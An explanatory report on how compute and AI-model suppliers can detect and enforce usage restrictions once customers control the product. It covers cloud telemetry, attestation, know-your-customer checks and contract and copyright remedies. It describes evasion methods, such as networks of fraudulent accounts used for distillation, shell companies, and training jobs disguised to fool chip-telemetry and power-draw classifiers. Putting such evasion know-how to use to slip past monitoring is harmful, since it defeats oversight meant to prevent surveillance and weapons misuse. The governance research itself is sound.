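# Enforcing usage restrictions on compute and AI models after customers gain operational control

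## What a supplier can still see and stop after handover

Companies that supply computing power and AI models usually forbid some uses of them. A cloud provider may ban mass surveillance on the servers it rents out, a model developer may ban weapons work, and a government may license chip exports on condition that no foreign military gets the chips. These usage restrictions are limits that a supplier, lender or government sets on what a customer may do with a product. Suppliers normally list theirs in an acceptable use policy, which the customer accepts as part of the contract.

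How far a supplier can enforce a usage restriction depends on who has operational control, meaning the practical power to run a system, see what it does and decide what it is for. A chatbot user has very little of this control because the developer runs the computers, receives every question and can close the account. A ministry that runs a downloaded model on its own chips in its own building has nearly all of it.

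A supplier that has given up operational control may still have leverage, meaning the ability to change another party's conduct by withholding or threatening something that party needs. Leverage is weaker than operational control because the supplier can only give the customer a reason to end a misuse and cannot end it directly.

### Six forms of delivery

A supplier gives up the least control when customers use a model over the internet. The developer or a cloud partner keeps the model on its own machines, and customers send requests through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another. Customers never receive the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights can run the model without the developer. Toh and Jain (2026) write in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that, while a developer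 hosts the model, it can monitor use, cap the rate of requests, spot anomalies, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, revoke a customer's access and withdraw the model altogether.

Much of this is already routine commercial practice. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business as of May 2026 and found that all four meter each request and tie it to an authenticated account. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for only 30 days by default, and customers can apply to have their content left out of them, so a provider that learns of misuse six months later may have no records to examine. Ansari also rated 20 techniques for governing models in use. Fifteen of them use technology already in commercial production, but none rated as adequate against a state-level deployer, an organisation with a government's resources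 that runs the model itself and can lie about what it is running.

Customers who rent cloud capacity run their own software on the provider's processors. A&O Shearman's *GPUaaS*, a law firm's guide to renting AI chips, describes services ranging from those the provider fully manages to "bare metal", where a single customer gets dedicated machines. Even with bare metal, the provider owns the hardware and bills for it, so it knows how many chips the customer uses and for how long. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that providers can probably tell from such data whether a customer is training a large model or serving a finished one to users. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but adds that nobody has systematically tested them on customers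 who disguise their work.

According to Heim and colleagues, a provider cannot check which code or data a customer is using without looking inside the customer's files. This is a serious gap for usage restrictions, since most of them concern purpose. A call centre transcribing its own calls and an intelligence agency transcribing intercepted ones can run up the same bill. For the same reason, the provider can easily cut off a whole account but cannot pick out one offending model within it unless it can see the code or data.

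In a locally operated cloud, a cloud company licenses its software to a domestic operator, which runs the data centre and signs up the customers. The cloud company learns only what the operator chooses or has agreed to report about those customers. It may still write software updates, but if the operator decides when to install them, the company can no longer use an update to switch anything off against the operator's will. How much control the company keeps varies by contract.

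A supplier whose model runs on an air-gapped system, one with no connection to outside networks, knows who the customer is but cannot see what the customer does with the model. Suppliers can have almost as little visibility into connected government systems. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, describes Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon as "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic can neither watch the use directly nor enforce the policy by technical means.

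When customers can download a model's weights, the supplier also no longer knows who they are. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download them, usually under a licence, and cannot recall the copies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which is a real obstacle for casual users but a small one for determined users, since other copies will exist. A developer can also publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it. Anyone with a copy can retrain it, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and Toh and Jain point out that they can do so without the developer's help or knowledge. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore emphasises choices made before release, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers, and treats distribution sites as the natural place for any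 later control over access.

A chipmaker that sells its chips outright keeps a record of the first buyer and little else. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, compared exported chips with rented ones. For exported chips, they found some control over the first destination, none over later transfers or use, and no way to halt that use. They said mechanisms built into the chip might one day change this. In April 2026, Ansari still classed the most ambitious of these, a tamper-resistant meter that counts a chip's calculations, as needing research, and cited an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the new chips to spread. The maker does, however, control future sales. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, gives its approved cloud partners priority access to scarce and newly released processors,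 according to A&O Shearman, and can withdraw that priority.

In the table, "stop it" means that the supplier can end the use without the customer's co-operation.

| Form of delivery | Identify the customer? | See the use? | Change the product? | Stop it? | Withhold future supply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model access over the internet | Yes, as an account; false identities get through | Yes, within the limits of logging and privacy terms | Yes, at any time | Yes | Yes |
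| Rented cloud capacity | Yes, though a reseller or shell company may hide the real user | Amount and broad type of computing, not its purpose | The service, not the customer's own software | Yes, by account | Yes |
| Cloud run by a local operator | The operator; its customers only if it reports them | Only what the operator passes on | Through updates, if the operator installs them | Usually not | Yes: updates, support, licences |
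| Model on an air-gapped customer system | Yes | No | Only with a new version that the customer installs | No | Yes: new versions and support |
| Downloaded weights | Often not | No | No; users may ignore a new version | No | Later models only, and only by not releasing them openly |
| Chips sold outright | The first buyer | No | Little; through driver updates that the owner accepts | No | Yes: new chips, parts and support |

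### Protected hardware and proof at a distance

Some suppliers hope to keep control of their product with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read or change. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from an industry body called the Confidential Computing Consortium, defines it as an environment in which outsiders cannot read data while the processor works on it, alter that data, or alter the program. Outsiders include the operating system, the system administrators, the machine's owner and anyone else with physical access to it.

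This can help or hinder enforcement, depending on who owns the machine. In a rented cloud, the protected area hides the customer's work from the provider, and Heim and Egan mention providers that deliberately designed such services so that they could not see that work. On a machine that the customer owns, the same technique can hide the supplier's model from the customer, who can then use the model but not copy it.

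The supplier also needs to know that the distant machine has such a protected area and is running the right program in it. Remote attestation is a device's signed proof of its identity and of the software it is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes how it works. The device measures its own software and signs the result with a key that its hardware protects. A verifier compares the measurements with the values it expects, and whoever has to decide whether to trust the device acts on the verifier's answer. In one example that closely fits AI suppliers, a manufacturer ships a device with an encrypted model on it and releases the decryption key only after the device passes the check, so a customer who has tampered with the software does not get the key.

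A supplier could use attestation to refuse its model to any machine where someone has removed the safeguards or the logging. Attestation establishes which program is running but not what the customer uses it for, and the same unaltered program can summarise intercepted messages or board minutes. A successful check also does not last. To keep control, the supplier would have to build the system to require fresh permission at intervals, which an air-gapped machine cannot get over a network.

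Protection also depends on who is attacking. The Confidential Computing Consortium excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as scraping a chip open or probing it with an electron microscope, from what these environments protect against. It also describes subtler leaks. For example, someone who measures the power a processor draws while it handles a secret key may be able to work out the key. The stated aim is to make attacks uneconomic, though governments may weigh the costs differently. A government with the machine in its own building is therefore about the hardest customer to hold to a rule this way. Uptake is limited even for easier cases. The hardware is on the market, but when Ansari checked, none of the four large providers offered attested execution through its model API.

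### The steps of enforcement

To enforce a usage restriction, a supplier has to learn of the misuse, tie it to a customer, decide that it breaks a rule, act, and prevent the customer from returning by another route. Much can go wrong even when the supplier hosts the model and sees every request. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), for example, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using its model Claude for distillation, or training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. By its count, they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

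The misuse was hard to detect because individual requests looked harmless. One typical prompt asked for an expert data analyst's insights. Variations on such a prompt revealed the misuse because they arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of co-ordinated accounts. A provider of rented capacity would not have had the prompts to compare. Suppliers that cannot see how their products are used depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the customer's own staff to report misuse. Even a cloud company may depend on such reports. Microsoft, for example, suspended services to an Israeli military unit in 2025 after press reports.

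Anthropic then tied the accounts to the three companies through IP addresses, request metadata and clues in the underlying infrastructure. In DeepSeek's case, it traced the metadata to particular researchers at the company. In some cases other firms had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Know-your-customer checks are meant to establish in advance who a customer is, who owns it and for whom it acts. Banks have long had to make such checks to prevent money laundering. In 2023 Heim and Egan proposed a similar check for cloud providers. It would apply to customers whose computing use passed a threshold, with a suggested level of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. They expected customers to evade it by using shell companies and splitting work among several providers, so they recommended that providers record each customer's ultimate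 owners and share information about customers near the threshold. The US government revoked the executive order on which they were building in January 2025.

Heim and Egan's threshold suits their purpose of finding very large training runs. They estimated that a run of that size would cost $350 million or more at 2023 prices. A surveillance database or a tool for choosing military targets could stay far below the threshold. Know-your-customer checks are also limited to identifying the renter. Providers can ask what the compute is for, but Heim and Egan concede that the answer would be difficult to verify.

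Anthropic could fairly easily decide that a rule had been broken, because it does not sell Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The three developers were therefore not allowed to use Claude, whatever they did with its answers. Distillation itself is a common and legitimate technique. Rules about purpose require more evidence. Whether a search of phone records is "mass surveillance" depends on whose records they are, how many there are and under what legal authority the customer holds them, and often only the customer knows these facts.

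Heim and colleagues mention several measures that a supplier running the service can take: turning off the offending workload, reducing the customer's resources, fining the customer, reporting it to the authorities and cutting it off completely. Only a supplier that still runs something can suspend service, meaning switch off all or part of it. The seller of a chip or a downloaded model can sue, or refuse to deal with the customer again.

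Anthropic had the most trouble keeping the developers from returning. They bought access from resellers that ran large networks of false accounts, and whenever Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the forbidden traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These developers were returning to the same supplier, which at least had a motive to look for them. A customer that one cloud provider has refused can also split its work among several others, as Ansari notes.

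### When the threat of a cut-off deters

A supplier that cannot catch every misuse may still discourage some of it. Suppose that a customer stands to gain G from a forbidden use. Let p be the chance that the supplier finds the misuse and cuts the customer off, and L the loss that the cut-off would cause. A customer who simply weighs expected gains against expected losses is deterred if

p × L ≥ G

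In an invented example, misuse is worth $50 million to the customer and a cut-off would cost it $200 million. The chance of being caught, p, must then reach 25% to deter misuse, because a quarter of $200 million is $50 million. If a rival supplier offered a good substitute, a cut-off would cost the customer only the $20 million price of moving. No value of p would then be enough, because even a customer certain of being caught would come out $30 million ahead.

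The chance p is smaller than it may look, because the supplier must learn of the misuse, trace it, judge it correctly and then be willing to act, which may mean giving up a large customer's business. If each of these four steps is equally likely to succeed once the earlier ones have, each needs about a 71% chance of success for p to reach 25%. Preventing banned customers from returning raises L, the loss from a ban, which is close to zero for a customer who can return under a new name within a day.

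The condition also assumes that the customer keeps the whole gain. If the supplier hosts the service and steps in early, the customer may lose part of it. If a cut-off destroyed half of the $50 million gain as well as causing the $200 million loss, p would need to be only about 22%. This lower threshold does not apply to suppliers of weights and chips, because their customers can keep using what they already have.

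Substitutes are the more common problem for model developers. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, told Anthropic in February 2026 that his department had many other vendors. A customer without willing vendors can turn to open-weight models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best closed models less than a year ahead of those. So for many purposes, a customer cut off by a closed-model developer loses only the advantage of using models that are some months ahead.

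Handover reduces both p and L. The supplier sees less of what the customer does, so it finds fewer violations, and the customer keeps the copy or the chip whatever happens. If p fell to 5% in the example, the threatened loss would have to be $1 billion. Only a supplier whose future deliveries the customer badly needs could make a threat of that size. Chip makers are the most likely to be in that position while their products are scarce, because AI chips become obsolete quickly and a customer who wants to keep up has to buy again.

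## What contracts and licences can enforce

A supplier that cannot switch off its product can still go to court. The outcome depends on what the supplier can prove and whether it has an intellectual property right, such as a patent or copyright, as well as a contract. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, but a patent or copyright owner can also sue infringers with whom it has no contract. This section mainly covers the law of the United States, where courts have decided the most relevant cases.

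### From discovery to remedy

Suppose a developer delivers a model to run on a customer's own servers, under a contract that forbids using it to track people without a court order. A journalist then reports that the customer is doing that. The developer would normally start with its audit right, a clause that lets it or an independent auditor inspect the customer's records and systems. Customers bargain to narrow such clauses, for instance to one audit a year, with 30 days' warning and no access to confidential files. A customer that is breaking the contract can use the warning period to hide the evidence.

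The supplier and customer may also disagree about which rules apply. TechTarget's *Business vs. provider* notes that suppliers often list banned uses in a separate policy because they can change it alone, whereas changing the contract requires both parties' consent. A customer with its own copy may argue that it accepted only the version in force on delivery.

If the developer finds enough evidence, it sends a notice of breach. Commercial contracts often then give the customer time to fix, or "cure", the breach. This works well for an unpaid invoice but badly for surveillance, because a customer that stops on the last day of the cure period keeps the model and everything it has learned about the people it tracked. Developers can avoid this by listing breaches that allow them to terminate the contract immediately.

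Termination ends the customer's right to use the product. A developer that hosts the model can close the account at the same time, but a customer with its own copy only has a duty to delete it. As *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) describes it, California's AI Transparency Act has the same weakness. A developer must revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled a system's ability to label its output as AI-generated, but the licensee then only has a duty to stop using the system.

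If the customer keeps breaking the restriction, the developer can ask a court for damages or an injunction. Contract damages aim to put the injured party in the position it would have been in had the other side kept the contract, according to Google's teaching text *Contract and Copyright Remedies Available under Open Source Licenses*. When a customer breaks a usage restriction, the developer is often already close to that position, because a compliant customer would have paid the same licence fee. Most of the harm falls on the people the customer tracked, who usually cannot sue because they are not parties to the contract. The developer may have lost other business because of the scandal, but it would have to prove how much.

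An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, is more useful to most developers than damages. Courts grant one for breach of contract only where money would not be an adequate remedy, so a developer whose loss is hard to price has a better case for an injunction than for damages. The developer still has to monitor compliance, because a court will punish the customer for ignoring the order only if there is proof that the prohibited use has continued.

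### When only the customer has the logs

Anthropic could count the exchanges in the distillation campaigns because they had passed through its own service. The developer in the example has only a newspaper article as evidence. In a US civil case, a claimant can normally demand the other side's relevant documents only if its complaint contains enough specific facts to make a breach plausible. An article that names the project and quotes an employee may be enough, but a suspicion that the customer has bought more processors than it needs probably is not.

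The customer must preserve relevant records once it expects a lawsuit, and a judge can penalise it for destroying them. But if the customer never logged its queries, it has no query logs to destroy. Even complete logs may not show whether the customer had a court order.

A contract can make a breach easier to prove by requiring the customer to keep logs for, say, two years and providing that missing logs count against the customer. It can also set the damages for each forbidden use in advance, which US courts will generally enforce if the amount is a reasonable forecast of the loss and not a penalty. The developer would then not have to prove how much it lost, but would still have to prove the forbidden use. Customers with a choice of suppliers can refuse such terms, and those planning to misuse a model have the most reason to refuse.

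### Sale and licence

Intellectual property rights give a supplier stronger remedies and more people to sue, but the supplier can lose those rights by selling the product. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the printer company Lexmark had sold some toner cartridges at full price and others at a discount through a "Return Program". Customers who wanted the discount had to sign a contract not to reuse or resell the cartridge, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Impression Products, Inc. v. Lexmark Int'l, Inc* (2017). Impression Products acquired used cartridges, refilled them and resold them, and Lexmark sued it for patent infringement. The Supreme Court held that a sale exhausts all of the seller's patent rights in the item, whatever restrictions the seller tries to impose and wherever the sale takes place, as Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Holds That Patent Exhaustion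 Applies to All Sales* (2017) reports.

The ruling also applies to AI chips. A chipmaker can make a buyer promise not to use the chips for surveillance or resell them to a foreign military, and can sue if the buyer breaks that promise. It usually has no claim against a company that later buys the chips second-hand, because that company promised nothing and the patent rights ended with the first sale. Haynes Boone, a law firm, quotes the court's view that contract law is also the only recourse when a licensed partner sells the product. Contract claims can be impractical even against direct buyers. Lexmark, for example, would have had to pursue its own customers over individual used cartridges.

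Software suppliers avoid exhaustion by licensing copies instead of selling them. In *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a customer is only a licensee if the supplier calls the deal a licence, significantly restricts transfers and imposes notable restrictions on use. Many contracts for commercial AI models would pass this test. Chipmakers also tend to license the drivers that their chips need, so they keep some legal control over later owners of the chips who want that software.

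### Conditions and promises

Even a supplier that licenses copyrighted software can treat only some breaches as infringement. Courts distinguish conditions, which limit what the licence permits, from covenants, which are promises about how the licensee will behave. A licensee that copies the software in breach of a condition infringes copyright because it has no permission to copy, while breaking a covenant gives the supplier only a contract claim.

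The remedies for breach of contract and copyright infringement differ greatly. A copyright owner can recover its losses and the infringer's profits from the infringement or, according to Google, choose statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work. It can also ask the court for an injunction, seizure of copies and its legal costs. If a customer paid $2 million for a model and made a $10 million profit from a forbidden project, a contract claim might win the developer almost nothing, whereas a copyright claim could recover whatever part of the $10 million came from infringement. Statutory damages would be less useful, because a model would probably count as one work and $150,000 is 1.5% of the customer's profit.

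The supplier won this argument in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen managed a project that gave away software for programming the chips in model trains. Its licence let anyone modify and distribute the software "provided that" they met certain terms, such as describing their changes. Katzer allegedly put some of the files into a competing product without the authors' names, the copyright notices or a description of the changes.

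The trial court saw only a possible breach of contract. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit disagreed. It held that "provided that" normally creates a condition under California law, and that the terms served an economic purpose because they led users back to the project. It added that such restrictions might mean little without injunctions, since any estimate of damages would be speculative. When the case returned to the trial court, that court still denied Jacobsen a preliminary injunction because he had not shown actual harm.

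*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) involved a term closer to a usage restriction. Blizzard, which publishes the online game World of Warcraft, forbade players to use bots that play on their behalf, and MDY sold one called Glider. As Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Rules on License Conditions Versus Contract Covenants* (2011) explains, the Ninth Circuit held that a breach is infringement only if it exceeds the licence's scope and involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or altering the software. Using Glider did neither, so breaking the ban on bots was only a breach of contract.

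The two cases suggest how courts might treat AI terms, if copyright applies to models at all. Bans on sharing copies and removing safeguards concern distribution and alteration, so they resemble Jacobsen's terms. A ban on mass surveillance concerns what someone uses an unaltered program for, which makes it much more like the ban on bots. Breaching it may therefore not infringe copyright, even if the licence calls it a condition.

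Wording can still decide a close case. Google cites rulings that treated a term as a promise because it was separate from the licence grant, or because the contract gave the licensee a period to fix a breach. A customer that negotiates such a period may therefore weaken the supplier's infringement claim.

Terminating the licence gives the supplier another way to claim copyright infringement. Blizzard's licence required players to destroy their copies when it ended, according to Barry Sookman's *Teachings from the Blizzard WoW case* (2010). A customer that keeps running copyrighted software after a valid termination has no licence, so the supplier no longer needs to show that the original restriction was a condition. For a model, this works only if copyright protects the weights.

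### Whether anyone owns model weights

Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, think copyright probably does not protect model weights. US copyright requires a human author, and although developers choose the training data and methods, an automated process sets the weights. The US Copyright Office compares a user's prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, with the machine determining how to carry them out. Henderson and Lemley think the same could be true of a developer's training choices. They also argue that weights are functional because they are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and copyright does not cover procedures. *Shadow Derivatives*, a *Texas Law Review* article, defends that exclusion as a deliberate policy to keep functional knowledge open to competitors.

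Courts give copyright protection to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, even though people cannot read it. Henderson and Lemley argue that model weights are different because object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, while nobody writes weights in any form. A developer could instead claim copyright in its selection of training data. But developers mostly collect other people's data with automated tools, and a developer that described its model as a copy of that data would help the authors and publishers who are suing it. Copyright probably protects the software that runs a model, but users can replace that software.

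*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports no settled precedent as of August 2026 on whether copyright protects model weights and, relying on Henderson and Lemley, describes protection as unlikely. Two European rulings concern a different issue, whether weights contain other people's works. A Munich court held that they can, while the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy, as The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports. If the Munich court is right, some authors whose works a model contains may have rights in it even if its developer has none.

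Without copyright protection, many AI terms rest on contract alone, and the developer has to show that the user agreed to them. Meta and Stability AI ask people to click to accept their terms before downloading a model from an official source, but others repost the models with different terms or none. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (Atkinson, 2025) notes that it is not always clear when a website's terms are enforceable. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), for example, a court rejected Meta's contract claim against a company that collected public data without logging in.

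Federal copyright law can also override, or preempt, a contract claim under state law. The argument is that companies should not be able to use standard terms to restrict copying that Congress chose to leave free. Appeals courts disagree about how far this goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a ban on commercial use of a database of telephone listings. It reasoned that a contract between two parties is not equivalent to a copyright, which restricts everyone. By contrast, the Second Circuit stopped a lyrics website from enforcing its ban on copying in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal trial judge in California rejected the social network X's attempt to stop a company from collecting and selling public posts. He objected that X was trying to set up its own private copyright system.

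These rulings threaten bans on copying and competition more than bans on harmful use. Henderson and Lemley think responsible-use terms are more likely to be enforceable, because a ban on impersonation, for instance, protects privacy rather than control over copies. Alsup also distinguished X's mass-market terms from a contract negotiated at arm's length by two sophisticated parties, so a signed contract with a large corporate customer should be fairly safe. Open-weight licences are the most vulnerable to this argument, since many users of those models have never dealt with the developer.

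### Other claims and recent rulings

Henderson and Lemley expect little from other federal laws. Since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, the main anti-hacking statute has not covered people who merely misuse material they may lawfully access. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) restricts bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, but the Copyright Office does not regard evading a model's safeguards as bypassing a lock. A New York judge later read the DMCA narrowly too, in December 2025. According to Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, the judge held that crawling a website in breach of its robots.txt file, which lists where automated visitors may go, did not break the anti-circumvention rules.

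Trade secret law looks more useful to developers of closed models. Henderson and Lemley stress that it permits reverse engineering and gives little protection to anything a company releases publicly. An open-weight developer has no secret left to protect. But weights may remain a trade secret if a developer delivers them to one customer under strict confidentiality. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act also covers people who use a secret knowing that it came from someone with a duty to limit its use, so that developer could sue a stranger who knowingly took a leaked copy.

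Rulings against Anthropic have since strengthened the case for enforcing terms of use. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' posts to train Claude. Anthropic argued that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims, which belong in federal court. On 30 March 2026, Trina Thompson, a federal judge in California, disagreed and sent the case back to state court. She found that Reddit's user agreement imposed duties that went beyond copyright, according to Mondaq's *Northern District Of California Court Holds State Tort And Contract Claims* (2026). In September, a judge allowed Reddit's claims for breach of contract, unfair competition and interference with its contracts to proceed, as National Law Review's *Terms of Service Just Got Teeth* (2026) reports. The Review places that ruling in federal court, but Anthropic's motion was a demurrer, which is a California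 state procedure.

The Reddit rulings weaken the preemption argument but do not defeat it. They do not decide whether Anthropic is liable, and Alsup had reached the opposite result in the same federal district two years earlier. A win for Anthropic would have made its own ban on distillation harder to enforce. Henderson and Lemley anticipated this conflict of interest. A company that trains on scraped data may not want courts to enforce terms of use too strictly.

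That may help explain why, in 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce a responsible-use term. People were openly using image generators such as Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people without their consent, in breach of the licence. San Francisco's city attorney sued website owners over such images, but the models' developers did not. In 2023, Meta sent takedown notices to sites hosting unofficial copies of its Llama model, then gave up as the copies spread and recipients contested the notices. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) described responsible-use terms as still untested in court.

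Terms of doubtful legal force can still affect behaviour. Companies like to avoid lawsuits, and Henderson and Lemley cite research showing that people feel bound by contracts even when the law would not enforce them. But Henderson and Lemley worry that the terms discourage honest safety researchers more than people with bad intentions, and would prefer legislatures to ban harmful uses directly. A statute would bind users who never agreed to the terms, although it would help little where the government itself is the user.

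### Government customers

A supplier has fewer remedies against a government. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, a federal statute, the owner of a patent or copyright that the US government infringes can sue only the United States, and can get only "reasonable and entire compensation", not an injunction. The same limit applies when a contractor infringes for the government with its authorisation or consent. Even if copyright protected model weights and a ban on surveillance were a true condition of the licence, an agency could continue the surveillance and pay compensation. If neither copyright nor a patent covers the use, § 1498 does not apply, and the supplier has to rely on its contract.

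Suppliers that bring contract claims against the federal government also mainly recover money. The standard terms for federal purchases of commercial products require the supplier to keep performing while a dispute is pending, so a supplier that suspends service over suspected misuse may itself breach the contract. Often the government will not have breached the contract at all. TechTarget says that AI providers generally allow governments "any lawful purpose" in national security work, and *Anthropic’s 'Supply Chain' Designation* (Manes, 2026) discusses the government's insistence on "all lawful uses" in its dispute with Anthropic.

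The government may also be able to compel supply. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and to fill them first. It shields the companies from liability to other customers for complying. It is less clear whether an order could remove a usage restriction. The Commerce Department's rules under the Act let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale, or if the order is for an item the supplier does not supply. A developer could argue that its acceptable use policy is an established term and that it has never sold a model without safeguards. The government could reply that "terms of sale" refers to things like price and delivery, and that the same model under a looser policy is not a new product.

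Other governments have their own protections. US states are largely immune from damages for infringing patents and copyrights. A supplier can sue a foreign government in US courts over its commercial dealings, but creditors cannot seize most of that government's property. A US court also cannot send anyone to inspect a ministry's servers in another country.

### A model passed on by a reseller

In a hypothetical example, a developer licenses a closed model to a reseller for $2 million. The reseller may install the model on customers' servers, but it must keep the weights confidential and include the developer's ban on tracking people without a court order in its own contracts. The reseller supplies the model to a security firm, which uses it to track journalists. All three are private US companies.

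| Who sues whom | Claim | What the claimant must prove | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer sues reseller | Breach of contract | The reseller left out the ban, or had guaranteed that its customers would obey it | Good for ending the contract; damages depend on provable loss or an agreed sum |
| Reseller sues security firm | Breach of contract | The firm accepted the ban and broke it | Good, if the reseller is willing to sue its own customer |
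| Developer sues security firm | Breach of contract | The firm accepted the ban, and its contract lets the developer enforce it | Fair; an injunction is more likely than large damages |
| Developer sues security firm | Copyright infringement | Copyright protects the weights, and the firm breached a condition tied to copying, altering or distributing them | Poor |
| Developer sues security firm | Misuse of a trade secret | The weights are still secret, and the firm knew of a duty to limit their use | Fair |
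| Developer sues security firm | Interference with contract | The firm knew of the reseller's promises and caused it to break them | Uncertain; the firm may argue preemption |

If the reseller left the ban out of its contract with the security firm, it has broken its own contract with the developer, but the firm has promised nothing and can continue the tracking. The developer might win money from the reseller without stopping it. If the reseller included the ban, and had promised the developer no more than that, it has done nothing wrong. The developer then has to pursue the firm, with which it has no contract.

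A careful developer would therefore require the reseller's contracts to name the developer as a party entitled to enforce the ban. The developer would also make the reseller liable for customers' breaches and require it to cut customers off on request. The reseller would then have a financial reason to check its customers, and the developer could sue the reseller as well as the customer.

If the security firm gives a copy to a foreign partner that knows nothing of the ban, the developer has no contract claim against the partner and only a doubtful copyright claim. Its best remaining option is to warn the partner that the weights are a trade secret and sue if the partner keeps using them, but it can do this only if it finds out that the copy exists.

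## How cloud providers find misuse and suspend service

A cloud provider can stop a customer without going to court, because it runs the machines and can switch them off. But it first has to know that something is wrong, which is difficult when it has promised not to read customers' files. In 2025, for example, Microsoft learned from journalists what the Israeli military, one of its largest government customers, was apparently storing in its data centres.

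### What a provider sees without opening files

Providers collect most of their information for ordinary reasons such as billing, security and planning. Heim and colleagues compare them with airlines, which must by law keep passenger records, check identities and sometimes refuse boarding.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, contact and payment details | Who opened the account and who pays | Who is behind a shell company or reseller |
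| Internet addresses and choice of data centre | Roughly where users connect from, and where their data is | The location of users who route traffic through another country |
| Chip-hours | The most computing the customer can have done | How efficiently it used the chips |
| Storage and network traffic | How much data the customer keeps, and when it moves | What the data contains |
| Power draw and readings from the chips | How busy the chips are, and probably whether they are training a model | Which model, and for what purpose |

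Customers pay for rented chips by the hour. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that providers can convert these chip-hours into total calculations:

operations = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the customer achieves. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and each chip can perform up to 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. The customer can perform at most about 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in that time. At 40% utilisation, a plausible figure for a large training run, the total is about 10<sup>25</sup>, a tenth of the 10<sup>26</sup> operations the same two authors suggested as a trigger for identity checks.

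Storage records are more useful than chip-hours for spotting a surveillance database. A provider charges for storage by amount and location, so it knows when a customer has put thousands of terabytes in a Dutch data centre. But it can't tell from those records whether the files are intercepted phone calls, satellite images or backups.

### Telling training from other work

Some proposed rules would restrict the training of powerful models but let customers run finished ones (inference). To enforce such a rule without reading code, a provider has to distinguish training from inference by the load each puts on the chips. Training produces a recognisable repeating pattern, because the chips process a batch of data, update the model's weights and start again. The load from inference depends more on when users send requests.

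The easiest evidence to collect comes from the chips, which routinely report their power use, memory use and how busy they are. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier from more than 1,400 such records, totalling over 100 hours. The records came from 93 training jobs, 40 inference jobs and 19 jobs that involved no machine learning. The researchers had disguised 59 of the training jobs as something else. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), a later paper, reports that the classifier was 98.2% accurate overall, but only 43% to 87% accurate on the hardest disguised jobs.

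Providers can collect more detailed data from chips, but doing so slows the chips down. Rahman and Tajdari cite a method called WAVE that recognises inference jobs with 87–93% accuracy from 24 internal counters. Reading those counters makes a program take 13 to 54 times as long, which paying customers would not accept.

A customer may also be able to falsify what the chips report. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by measuring the current in the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a high-end AI chip. A sensor clipped around the cables took ten million readings a second. They recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 open-weight language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training from inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data.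 Weight updates seem to make training identifiable.

Gargiulo and Kulp then took the customer's role and rewrote the training program in four ways to make it look like inference. They trained the detector on some of these disguises and tested it on one it had never seen. It caught at least 99% of the disguised training for three of the four disguises but did worse on the fourth, so a determined customer could still have evaded detection.

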